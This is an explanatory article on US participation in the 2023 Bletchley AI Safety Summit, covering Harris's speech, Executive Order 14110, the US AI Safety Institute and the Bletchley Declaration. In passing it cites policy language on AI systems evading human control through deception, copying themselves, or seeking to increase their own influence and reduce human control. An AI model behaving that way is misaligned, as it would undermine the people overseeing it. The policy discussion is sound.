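# The Biden administration at the Bletchley and Seoul AI safety summits

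## How the United States came to the first AI safety summit

The AI Safety Summit of 1 and 2 November 2023 was the first global summit on the safety of artificial intelligence. The British government held it at Bletchley Park, the estate where codebreakers deciphered German messages during the Second World War. It kept the meeting small, with about 100 participants from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society groups. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a non-binding statement called the Bletchley Declaration. South Korea hosted a second summit in Seoul in May 2024.

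Vice President Kamala Harris represented the United States at Bletchley in place of President Joe Biden, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo also attended. Harris had been meeting unions and civil rights groups about harm people were already suffering from AI, while Raimondo's department had just been given the job of collecting safety test results from the developers of the most powerful models. The hosts' chosen subject was much closer to Raimondo's work than to Harris's.

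### Sunak's plan and the British agenda

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced the summit on 7 June 2023, the day before he met Biden at the White House. A week earlier, hundreds of AI scientists and executives had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, mentions that warning near the top. National ambition was also a motive. According to ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023), Sunak hoped for a global AI regulator based in Britain and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

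Sunak (2023) gave the fullest account of his reasons in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, a week before the summit. He argued that the only people testing AI for safety were the companies building it, that competition gave them reasons to hurry, and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He also said that countries had no shared understanding of the dangers, so he wanted a first international statement on them and an expert panel modelled on the one that advises governments on climate change. He had invited China, against some advice, because he thought no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. He called the most extreme danger, that humanity might lose control of AI "completely", unlikely and told his listeners not to lose sleep over it, but he took it seriously because the outcome would be so bad and many of the developers were themselves worried.

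Sunak announced an AI safety institute, a government body that would test new models, instead of proposing a law. He said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible rules for something they did not yet understand.

The summit's agenda focused on "frontier AI". *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction for participants, defined this as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. In late 2023 that mostly meant the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, the examples in *Frontier AI*, the government's discussion paper for the summit. Officials chose to concentrate on two dangers that together make up frontier risk, the severe harm that the most advanced models might cause. One was misuse, for instance a terrorist group getting a model's help with a biological weapon or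 a cyberattack. The other was loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways that people cannot correct or stop.

Present harms are the damage that AI systems already in use do to people, such as discrimination, wrongful arrest, deepfake abuse and disinformation. Many of these harms can happen without a frontier model. For example, an employer's screening software can turn women away from interviews even if it is far from the state of the art.

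British officials did not deny any of this. Their own definition of AI safety covered physical, psychological and economic harm, at any scale from one person to the whole world. But they argued that the summit should be narrow and leave bias, misinformation and mass automation to the bodies already working on them: the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe, the Group of Seven's "Hiroshima Process" on AI, and national governments. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said in ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) that Sunak had chosen existential risk to avoid duplicating other work.

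This argument had some merit. The G7 did publish a code of conduct for AI companies two days before the summit opened, and the G7 lacked the mix of countries that Britain wanted, from every region and income group, as *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* from the Washington think tank CSIS points out. But the G7 code was voluntary, and the national half of the argument was weak in Britain's own case because its "domestic process" was a white paper titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, and the government had just promised not to hurry to regulate.

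### Catastrophe first or present harms first

When Britain set its agenda, people working on AI policy had been arguing all year about which risks should come first. Those who put catastrophic risk first argued that a disaster on the scale of a pandemic would be far worse than anything AI had yet done, and that by the time a dangerous system existed it might be too late to start work on safeguards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told ITPro Today that the discussion should not wait until "the eve of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, an AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence). He did not dismiss concerns about bias and disinformation, but thought the long-term risk was just as important.

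Those who put present harms first answered that AI was already hurting people, and that the evidence for this was much better than the evidence for superintelligence. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, told ITPro Today that AI was "already causing problems in the present" and called for democratic regulation and independent oversight. Many researchers and campaigners went further and suspected that a government courting technology companies might like to talk about a future catastrophe because it could do so without committing to a law about today's products.

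The word "frontier" was criticized on the same ground. When four leading AI companies launched an industry body in July 2023, they defined frontier models as those that *exceed* the most advanced existing ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reports that Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called this "an undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of governance. The British wording, "match or exceed", partly answered the objection because it included the best models already on the market, but it did nothing for people harmed by older or simpler systems.

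The two camps argued heatedly, but it is less clear how far they contradicted each other. They did disagree about evidence. The British discussion paper acknowledged that some experts thought the risks overstated, and that AI agents of the time often got stuck in loops and failed at most tasks. But a person can accept both sets of risks, and the UK government's summary of the summit said participants had noted that work on one did not exclude work on the other. The camps were really competing for attention and legislative effort, which are scarce, and a two-day meeting has room for only some topics. People who believed in catastrophic risk also did not have to share Sunak's restraint. Dragos Tudorache, one of the lawmakers steering the European Union's AI legislation, complained that it made no sense to see a substantial risk and then "do nothing about it".

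By the opening morning, Britain had made some room on the agenda for AI's present harms. In *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, Donelan listed four themes: global security, unpredictable advances, loss of control and the integration of AI into society. She acknowledged that some of the risks were already harming people.

### Washington's road to the summit

The United States backed the summit early. In *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* on 8 June, Biden (2023) spoke of making sure that AI and other new technologies developed "safely and responsibly", but left it to Sunak to bring up the summit. In the White House's *The Atlantic Declaration* (2023), a joint economic statement from the same day, the United States welcomed the summit and firmly committed itself "to attend at a high level". The declaration also described the summit's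 purpose as action on safety and security "at the frontier of this technology", so the United States knew about the narrow focus and endorsed it from the start.

At home, the administration worked on both kinds of risk. In May, Biden and Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. In July, Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders, among them the heads of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and AARP, which represents older people. The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* lists the cases they brought: older people whom scammers had targeted with AI, women who lost job interviews because of a biased algorithm, and warehouse workers who skipped breaks and risked injury because automated trackers were timing them. Harris rejected what she called the "false choice" between innovation and protecting the public.

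Vice President Harris's interest in AI predated the summit. In 2022 the administration published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of nonbinding principles. In remarks reproduced by the voter-information group Vote Smart, Harris later said that work on it began before generative AI had caught the world's attention, and that it responded to "predictable threats" such as algorithmic discrimination, privacy violations and deepfakes.

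On 21 July, the same month as Harris's meeting, Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House to announce voluntary commitments. The administration had consulted 20 governments, including Britain's and South Korea's, and wanted the commitments to complement the coming summit, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

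The central promise was red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm to find its weaknesses. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which sets out the eight commitments, the companies agreed to test whether their models could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, hack, or copy themselves, and to test for bias and discrimination. They also promised to guard their model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work, which a thief could use to run it elsewhere), to develop ways of marking AI-generated images and sound, and to publish reports on each major new model, including its effects on fairness.

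The scope clause skewed the commitments towards future models. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to those more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else then released. Those commitments therefore excluded the systems people were using in July 2023, as Strait had complained. There was no penalty for breaking a promise, and the White House itself called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations.

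Raimondo took a more visible role in September. She and Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, convened eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, which also took on the commitments (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, two days before the summit opened. An executive order directs federal agencies and can draw on powers that Congress has already granted, but it cannot create new law. Biden began the lengthy order by writing of AI's potential for "both promise and peril".

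The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model", its key term for frontier risk, as a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples are making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The third example put loss of control into an American legal text before the Bletchley summit began.

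The White House attached several duties to this category:

- Using the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require developers to report their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of their red-team tests. Until her department set its own criteria, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences.
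- The Secretary of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction.
- Agencies that fund life-science research had to make their grantees buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed a new framework for screening orders.

At least as many provisions dealt with present harms. The Secretary of Labor had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they use AI in hiring. The housing department had to explain how tenant-screening software that uses criminal or eviction records might break fair housing law. Biden also encouraged the independent regulators to use their full powers to protect consumers from fraud, discrimination and threats to privacy.

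The order required frontier developers to report, but it mostly produced guidance on hiring and housing and encouragement on consumer issues, partly because a president cannot simply command independent regulators. Existing law made this difference less lopsided. American law already banned discrimination in jobs and housing whatever tool an employer or landlord used, while no existing law made a developer hand over its test results. Even so, the order did not fit neatly with that week's press coverage. ITPro Today contrasted Sunak's "doomsday scenarios" with a White House busy with "tangible problems". That was fair about the tone of the speeches, but the strongest new duties fell on the builders of frontier models. Karen Pierce, the British ambassador in Washington, saw no conflict and welcomed the new measures as a contribution to a shared agenda.

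The order lasted less than fifteen months. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) shows. Some tasks in Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 nevertheless resemble those in Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

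### Harris goes in Biden's place

On the eve of the summit, Stickings reported in *Kamala Harris to urge AI summit to look beyond doomsday risks* that several leaders besides Biden had declined the invitation and that Downing Street had to play down talk of a snub. France and Germany were expected to send middle-ranking ministers, so Harris, as vice president, was a senior guest by comparison, and her attendance kept the promise made in June. A White House official told reporters that many people wanted an "overriding focus" on catastrophic threats, but that Harris would use her time in Britain to press the case for addressing harms "happening here and now".

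The White House had announced that Harris would use the trip to argue for human, civil, labour and consumer rights, privacy, international rules that reflected democratic values, a place for civil society in making policy, and accountability for companies. The list did not mention catastrophic risks. Her office also helped get civil society leaders invited, amid worries that Britain would invite mostly industry, according to an unnamed source in ITPro Today. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who had attended Harris's July meeting, was one of those expected at Bletchley.

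Raimondo was responsible for the other half of the administration's policy, including enforcement of the reporting rule for frontier models. NIST, the standards agency in her department, was to issue the guidance on red-teaming and would soon house the US AI Safety Institute, which she announced at the summit. Harris spoke at the American embassy in London on 1 November, the day before she joined the summit. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) told her audience that she meant to speak "more broadly".

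## Harris's London speech on the full spectrum of AI risk

Harris spoke from 1:43 to 1:59 p.m., during the summit's first day at Bletchley Park, 50 miles to the north. Nadia Bilbassy-Charters (2023) reported in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023* that about 250 guests had come to the embassy from companies, universities, civil society and partner countries, including the former prime minister Theresa May.

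Half an hour before Harris began, the White House sent reporters a background note, which Bilbassy-Charters reproduced. The speech was meant to define AI safety, offer a vision of AI that served the public interest, and present American policy as "a model for global action". Harris had often asked "existential to whom?" when she talked about AI. Officials explained that catastrophic risks are existential to humanity, but harms that people already suffer "can feel existential to individuals". They also asked whose biases go into the code, who gains from fast adoption and who has had a say. Although Britain's summit was opening that day, they promised that Harris would "re-assert US global leadership on AI".

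### From bioweapons to a lost health plan

Harris began by saying that leaders in government, business and civil society had a duty to make sure AI develops in a way that protects the public from harm and lets everyone share the benefits. She discussed the worst harms first, citing cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and AI-made biological weapons that could endanger millions of lives. She said people often call these existential threats because they could threaten the existence of humanity. She called these threats profound and said they demanded global action.

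But Harris said other threats were already causing harm and "to many people, also feel existential". Her examples were an older man thrown off his healthcare plan by a faulty algorithm, a woman threatened by an abusive partner with explicit deepfake photographs, a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and people unable to tell fact from fiction because of a flood of AI-enabled disinformation. After each example, she asked whether it was not also existential, for the man, the woman, the father's family and democracy respectively.

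Harris therefore concluded that AI safety has to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", meaning both threats to humanity as a whole and threats to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable people.

Harris's examples mattered because anyone who accepted her definition would have had to look beyond the frontier models that Britain had convened the summit to discuss.

### Does the argument need the word "existential"?

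In debates about AI, an existential risk usually means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. When Harris applied the word to the man without a health plan, it meant the ruin of one life, and when she applied it to democracy, it meant the end of a form of government. She also moved from saying that these harms *feel* existential to asking whether they *are*. It would be a mistake to argue that because AI safety must deal with existential threats, and a lost health plan is an existential threat, AI safety must deal with lost health plans. The word has a different meaning in each premise. Even her catastrophic examples did not quite fit the usual meaning, since humanity would survive a weapon that killed millions.

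Harris's conclusion follows from the duty she began with, even without the word "existential". If leaders must protect the public from serious harm by AI, they must deal with wrongful imprisonment and engineered pandemics, because both are serious harms. British officials could hardly object, since their own definition of AI safety already covered harm at any scale.

Harris's wordplay encourages listeners to see a wrongful arrest as being as serious as extinction, but the duty to protect people does not support that. She never ranked the two kinds of risk. She asked governments to manage "all these dangers" without saying how they should divide money, staff or legislative time between them. A broad definition of AI safety also does not determine what a two-day meeting should cover, and Harris did not address Britain's practical argument that other bodies were already working on present harms.

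Harris did not mention loss of control, although it was one of the two dangers Britain had chosen for the summit and Biden had signed an order covering it two days earlier. Both of her catastrophic examples involved AI used as a weapon. She may have kept to these because a general audience can grasp them easily and they fit existing security policy, but her account of frontier risk omitted the possibility that many of the people warning about extinction feared most.

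The sharpest attack came from Angus Colwell in the *Spectator*, a conservative British weekly. In *Kamala Harris doesn’t get AI*, he pointed out that people already throw the elderly off health plans, spread lies and jail the innocent without AI. This objection is weak, because these harms still matter when AI causes them, and one faulty algorithm can repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases. It does raise the fair question of whether software makes more of these mistakes than the people it replaces, and Harris offered no figures on that. Colwell also criticized her priorities, writing that sometimes the issue really is that the technology "might kill all of us", whatever happens to our rights. Harris had declined to say which risk should come first, so she had no answer to this.

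Colwell also accused Harris of picking a side. Her words don't support this, since she called the catastrophic threats profound "without question", but her emphasis does to some extent. In the White House transcript, she describes those threats in two sentences and then gives four examples of present harms. White House staff seemed happy with that reading, since *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision* recommended a *New York Times* report headlined "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris".

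### What Harris announced

Harris's aides told POLITICO that she "doesn't like to come empty handed" on foreign trips and had pushed colleagues to finish the executive order in time, according to an article reprinted in the Tech Oversight Project's *Kamala Harris seizes agenda as Rishi Sunak’s AI summit kicks off* (2024). She arrived with a long list of initiatives, set out in the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023). Of these, only the US AI Safety Institute focused on frontier models.

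Harris said that 30 countries had now joined the US declaration on the responsible military use of AI, although the White House list names 31. The declaration, issued in February 2023, sets norms on obeying the laws of war, training personnel, building in safeguards, and testing and legally reviewing systems. Most of the countries that had joined were American allies, and neither China nor Russia was among them. Support kept growing for a while, and by March 2024 the declaration had 54 endorsing states, which met in Washington's first plenary on the subject and planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

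That momentum seems to be gone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* refers to training and support "previously done" under the declaration and suggests that other countries take over this work. The United States has also stepped back from a separate series of summits on military AI. In February 2026, it and China declined to endorse the outcome document of the third summit. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, counted 40 states that endorsed it, compared with more than 60 for the previous summit's document.

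Harris also announced that ten philanthropies, including the Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla foundations, had committed $200 million to public-interest work on AI. They planned to coordinate new grants on protecting democracy and rights, innovation for the public good, workers, transparency, and international rules. Smaller announcements included a virtual hackathon to build tools that block AI-voiced scam calls and an appeal for international standards on labelling AI-generated content.

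Harris went further on legislation than Sunak, her host. He had promised six days earlier not to rush to regulate, but she wanted Congress to act "swiftly" on AI and privacy. She did not name a bill. She called the companies' voluntary commitments only a first step, because "in the absence of regulation and strong government oversight" some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers, public safety and democracy. She also reminded companies that existing consumer protection and privacy laws applied to them.

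Congress passed no general AI law before Harris and Biden left office in January 2025. President Trump proposed a legislative framework in March 2026 that covers child protection, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce. The summary in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) does not mention discrimination.

### The rules for the government's own AI

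The most durable item on the list was a set of draft rules for federal agencies that use AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, published the draft on the day of the speech. It received 208 written comments in about five weeks, according to OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024).

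Harris presented the final version in March 2024 as a follow-up to her London speech. In remarks that the White House published, she said that a veterans' hospital that wanted to use AI to help doctors diagnose patients, for example, would first have to show that the system's diagnoses were not racially biased. Each agency also had to appoint a chief AI officer and publish a yearly list of its AI systems, including the risks those systems posed and how the agency was managing them.

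The details are in a memo by OMB's director, Shalanda Young (2024), *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Young set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety, and told agencies to adopt them by 1 December 2024 or stop using the system. Before using such a system, an agency had to assess its likely impact, test it in realistic conditions, and have someone who had not helped to build it review the results. Where rights were at stake, the agency had further duties:

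- It had to check whether the system performed worse for some demographic groups, and whether it used other data as a stand-in for a trait such as race or age.
- It had to stop using the system for decisions if it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination.
- It had to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them and, where practicable, give them a human review and a way to opt out in favour of a person.

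These were real obligations, and they matched the harms in Harris's speech more closely than anything else she announced, but they applied only to the federal government's own systems. They did not stop a private insurer from cancelling health plans by algorithm or protect a woman whose partner was threatening her with deepfakes. Young did not require agencies to impose the practices on bodies that receive federal grants, so a local police force could spend federal money on facial recognition without following them. Even within the government, the practices did not bind the intelligence agencies, and a chief AI officer could waive a requirement that would interfere with critical operations.

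The rules remained, in altered form, after the executive order behind them ended. In April 2025, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, by Trump's budget director, Russell Vought (2025), replaced Young's memo but kept testing, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and appeals for what he called "high-impact AI". Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) found the continuity between the two administrations more striking than the change. But some of the lost protections were closely related to Harris's examples. Vought's minimum practices include no separate test for disparities between demographic groups and no opt-out, and Brookings noted that his list of sensitive uses no longer included copying a person's likeness without consent.

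Vought gave agencies another year to comply. By the April 2026 deadline, the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance records for its 90 high-impact systems. Some of these help review breast exams and colonoscopies, so compliance had become almost routine in the hospital setting Harris had used as an example. It was less evident for facial recognition, another of her examples. The Department of Homeland Security, whose agents identify people with a face-matching app called Mobile Fortify, had published no update, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

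Both memos cover AI only when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised agencies that software for evaluating job applicants generally falls outside this definition if an official independently reviews its work, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that a tool can strongly influence who gets a job and still be exempt from the safeguards. Biased hiring software was among the complaints civil rights leaders brought to Harris in July 2023.

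### Who led the week

The speech drew some criticism in Britain. Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, said in Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) that the US "definitely cut across the summit". He thought the timing of the American announcements was "insensitive" because Sunak was trying to show that Britain was in the lead. Harris had also invited research groups to a closed-door event at the embassy that afternoon, so some guests might have to leave Bletchley early. Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI risks* (2023) quotes an official in Britain's technology department, who said that the American "policy blitz" was not necessarily a bad thing, but that "we would obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early".

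Both governments denied any rift. A British official told Bloomberg that Washington had shared its plan for an institute months before and had timed the announcement to fit the summit. Sunak said the Americans had done "the opposite" of stealing his thunder, and he told Harris at Downing Street that evening that her speech was "incredibly significant", according to the White House's *Remarks by Vice President Harris and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (2023). As the summit's host, Sunak could be expected to say this, but the official's account of advance notice is specific and nobody contradicted it.

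The United States seems to have been competing with Britain even as the two coordinated, and the scheduling of Harris's speech looks deliberate. Bloomberg reported that she delivered the speech away from the summit to get more press attention, and her aides told POLITICO that she wanted other countries, including Britain, to use the American approach as their blueprint. The background note had described much the same aim.

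Washington's advantage probably came less from the speech than from its authority over AI companies. Most of the leading ones were American, and Biden's order placed binding duties on them, while Britain's testers still relied on their goodwill. Dev Saxena of the consultancy Eurasia Group told GZERO Media (2023) that Downing Street deserved credit for "a great event", but that the White House's plans were the most detailed any American administration had produced on AI.

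Freddy Gray's *Spectator* article *Kamala Harris's brain-dead AI plan* mocked the speech before Harris gave it. The Republican National Committee circulated a clip of the speech, the Washington Examiner reported. The Tech Oversight Project, an American campaign group, led a coalition of technology safety, labour and competition advocates who wrote to thank Harris for drawing attention to harms people were already suffering. The group publicized the letter again in July 2024, when she was running for president.

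Matt Clifford, Sunak's lead official on the summit, responded to Harris's argument. He told reporters at Bletchley that the distinction between short-term and long-term risks was "overblown", because companies were already training models that were in some cases 50 times more powerful than the current ones. If he was right, frontier risk was also urgent, and "long-term" was a poor name for it. But Harris's complaint was about who gets hurt rather than how soon, and Clifford's point did not address the harm that older, cruder systems had already caused, such as a man's imprisonment.

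## The United States at Bletchley Park and the Bletchley Declaration

On the morning of Harris's London speech, Raimondo spoke for the United States at the summit's opening session. She sat on stage next to Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, and they took turns explaining how their governments were responding to AI risk, according to The Washington Post's *Global Adversaries and Allies Reach First Agreement on Containing AI Risks* (2023). Senior officials from the two countries rarely met at the time. Two weeks earlier, Raimondo's department had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China.

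### Raimondo on the most advanced AI

In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, Raimondo (2023) said the delegates had come "to address the unique dangers of the most advanced AI". She warned that people might misuse the systems and that the systems "may not operate as we intend". These were the two parts of frontier risk that Britain had chosen for the summit. The second phrase is mild and could describe an ordinary malfunction as well as loss of control, but Harris did not raise the subject at all in her speech.

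Raimondo did not mention discrimination, deepfakes, elections or workers. She described the companies' voluntary commitments on testing, limiting harmful capabilities and protecting models from unauthorized release, but left out their promises on bias. Of the duties in Biden's executive order, she described only those of frontier developers.

Raimondo gave the first American speech at Bletchley, and it did not include Harris's broad definition of AI safety. She was addressing a summit on frontier AI, and her department had to collect the developers' test results, so she talked about that work. Nothing suggests that she and Harris disagreed.

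Raimondo ended her speech with international cooperation. She recalled that the superpowers had worked together on nuclear weapons, and said AI was a more complex problem because it involved every nation and private companies. She wanted every country to help keep dangerous AI technologies out of "the wrong hands". Wu was beside her, and she did not say whose hands she meant. Bloomberg quoted her as saying "we will compete as nations", a blunter line that is not in her prepared text.

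### The US AI Safety Institute

Raimondo's main announcement, six days after Sunak announced Britain's AI safety institute, was that the United States would create its own. NIST would run it. NIST writes standards and guidance, mostly for voluntary use, so the institute could not order a developer to do anything.

According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the institute would lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". It would help develop standards for safety, security and testing, and for authenticating AI-generated content. It would also provide environments where researchers could evaluate "emerging AI risks" and address "known impacts".

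Authenticating content is clearly useful against the deepfakes and disinformation that Harris raised in her speech, and "known impacts" could include almost any harm. The institute's stated remit therefore left it some room to work on present harms, although advanced models were the priority.

The institute was to rely heavily on outsiders. On 2 November, NIST (2023) invited organizations to join a consortium whose members would contribute expertise, data, models or facilities under research agreements. It asked for specialists in measuring AI, explaining how it works, "responsible AI", and studying technology together with the people who use it. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, wanted "impacted communities" to collaborate with companies and agencies. But applicants needed relevant technical capabilities, which favoured large developers over groups such as tenants' unions.

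Harris told reporters on 2 November that the executive order had created the institute, but the Commerce Department described it as a way to carry out tasks the order had given the department. Congress had passed no law to establish it.

Raimondo also promised a formal partnership with the British institute. The two governments formed it in April 2024, she recalled in *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*. In CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, Michael Frank called the two bodies complementary. He expected the Americans to turn NIST's existing voluntary framework for managing AI risks into evaluation methods that federal agencies could use when writing rules. The British would test new models themselves, with priority access to powerful computers.

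### The text of the Declaration

The British government published the agreed text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration begins with AI's benefits and affirms that AI should be safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". In its second paragraph, it notes that people already encounter AI in housing, employment, education, health and justice. Several of the complaints Harris had heard in July, and several of her London examples, came from these areas.

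The third paragraph is about present harms. The countries recognized "significant risks" in those parts of daily life and listed fairness, accountability, human oversight, bias, privacy and human rights among the issues to address. They added the risks of manipulated and deceptive content, which they called "unforeseen" although deepfakes were already known in 2023. They agreed that all of these issues were "critically important" and affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". This language was about as strong as Harris could have wanted, but the only action the countries attached to it was to "welcome" the efforts of other forums.

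In the declaration's fourth paragraph, the signatories addressed frontier AI, which they defined much as Britain had, although they also included some specialized systems with harmful capabilities. They saw "substantial risks" from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control". They were "especially concerned" about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and that frontier systems might amplify risks such as disinformation. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and called a better understanding of these risks "especially urgent".

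The declaration therefore includes disinformation in its discussion of frontier AI, although Harris had cited it as an example of a harm already under way. That discussion includes nothing comparable to her examples of the wrongful arrest and the lost health plan.

The declaration distinguishes frontier risk from the wider range of AI risks more sharply in its commitments. The countries resolved to cooperate on "the broad range of risks" through existing forums, but on frontier risk they resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation, including at future summits. They gave frontier developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and reduce harmful capabilities. Their joint "agenda for addressing frontier AI risk" called for a shared scientific understanding of the risks and national policies to keep people safe from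 them. The countries also backed a research network on frontier safety.

The countries did not rule out joint work on present harms, but they wrote no agenda for it. The British government's own account put even less emphasis on those harms. *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) described the frontier risks at length and then added that countries "also noted" other risks, including bias and privacy, which is much weaker wording than the declaration's "critically important".

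The declaration leaves governments free to choose their own AI policies. The signatories agreed to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, which echoes the title of Britain's white paper. They could classify risks "where appropriate", which suited the European Union, whose draft AI law sorted systems by risk. They wrote twice that policies could vary with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They promised to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risk.

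No country promised to pass a law, test a model or spend money, and the Declaration set no deadline or penalty. The United States could endorse it without changing its policy. The Declaration encouraged frontier developers to be more open, and Biden's order already required some of them to report to the government. Raimondo's institute was the kind of public testing capacity the countries said they wanted.

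### What is known about the drafting

Harris's speech cannot have shaped the wording of the Declaration. Donelan told delegates in her opening speech that the Declaration had been "published this morning" and that countries had agreed on it before they arrived. The Independent's *‘World-first’ Bletchley declaration on AI safety agreed ahead of summit* (2023) is timestamped 11:51 a.m., almost two hours before Harris began speaking in London.

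American negotiators could still have pressed her case in the preceding weeks. A draft dated 16 October gives some evidence of what changed. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported parts of it in *Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable of causing ‘catastrophic harm’* and said that officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Published Declaration |
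|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Source of catastrophic harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Frontier systems | "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |

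The negotiators removed the image of an AI system seeking power. They also removed every use of the word "dangerous", which appears four times in the reported parts of the draft. But changing "significant, even catastrophic" harm to "serious, even catastrophic" did not weaken the text. The British press release still used the draft's phrase "potentially dangerous".

It is unclear who wanted these changes. Milligan and Deutsch reported that the European Commission asked for a process of collaboration on frontier safety and an approach that fitted its own legislation. They reported no American requests, and there seems to be no public record of any. Matt Clifford told the Washington Post that the US had been "our closest partner on this", so American officials probably had ample opportunity to comment. The strong language on present harms is consistent with Harris's position, but several other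 governments, including Britain's, could have asked for it.

### One text with China

Sunak was proudest of the list of signatories. In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023), he said that critics had been wrong to oppose inviting China and to think that it would never agree.

Frontier risk may have been the easiest subject for rivals to agree on. Soon after the summit, the computer scientist Wendy Hall (2023) suggested in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* that "nebulous long-term risks" could bring countries together more easily than divisive current problems. Biological weapons fit this argument well. Nearly all the countries at Bletchley, including the United States and China, already belonged to the treaty banning them, and CSIS expected these countries to agree on safety measures fairly easily. Cybersecurity fits only because delegates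 seem to have limited the discussion to criminals and other non-state attackers, whereas many people working on AI and cybersecurity in Washington were worried about China itself.

Hall's point holds better for joint action than for joint language, since China also endorsed the paragraph on human rights, fairness and privacy. That paragraph is worded only in general terms, and a government could sign it without changing its practices. Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, quoted the Oxford researcher Sihao Huang, who said that China used advanced computer vision for surveillance at home, "perhaps somewhat counter" to values it signed up to abroad.

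Wu said in his speech that AI must always remain under human control. He also defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations had a right to develop and use the technology. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took that last remark as a reference to the American chip restrictions. He told Henshall that it would be a mistake to see the two countries "coming together on AI", because the United States had "declared something close to economic war".

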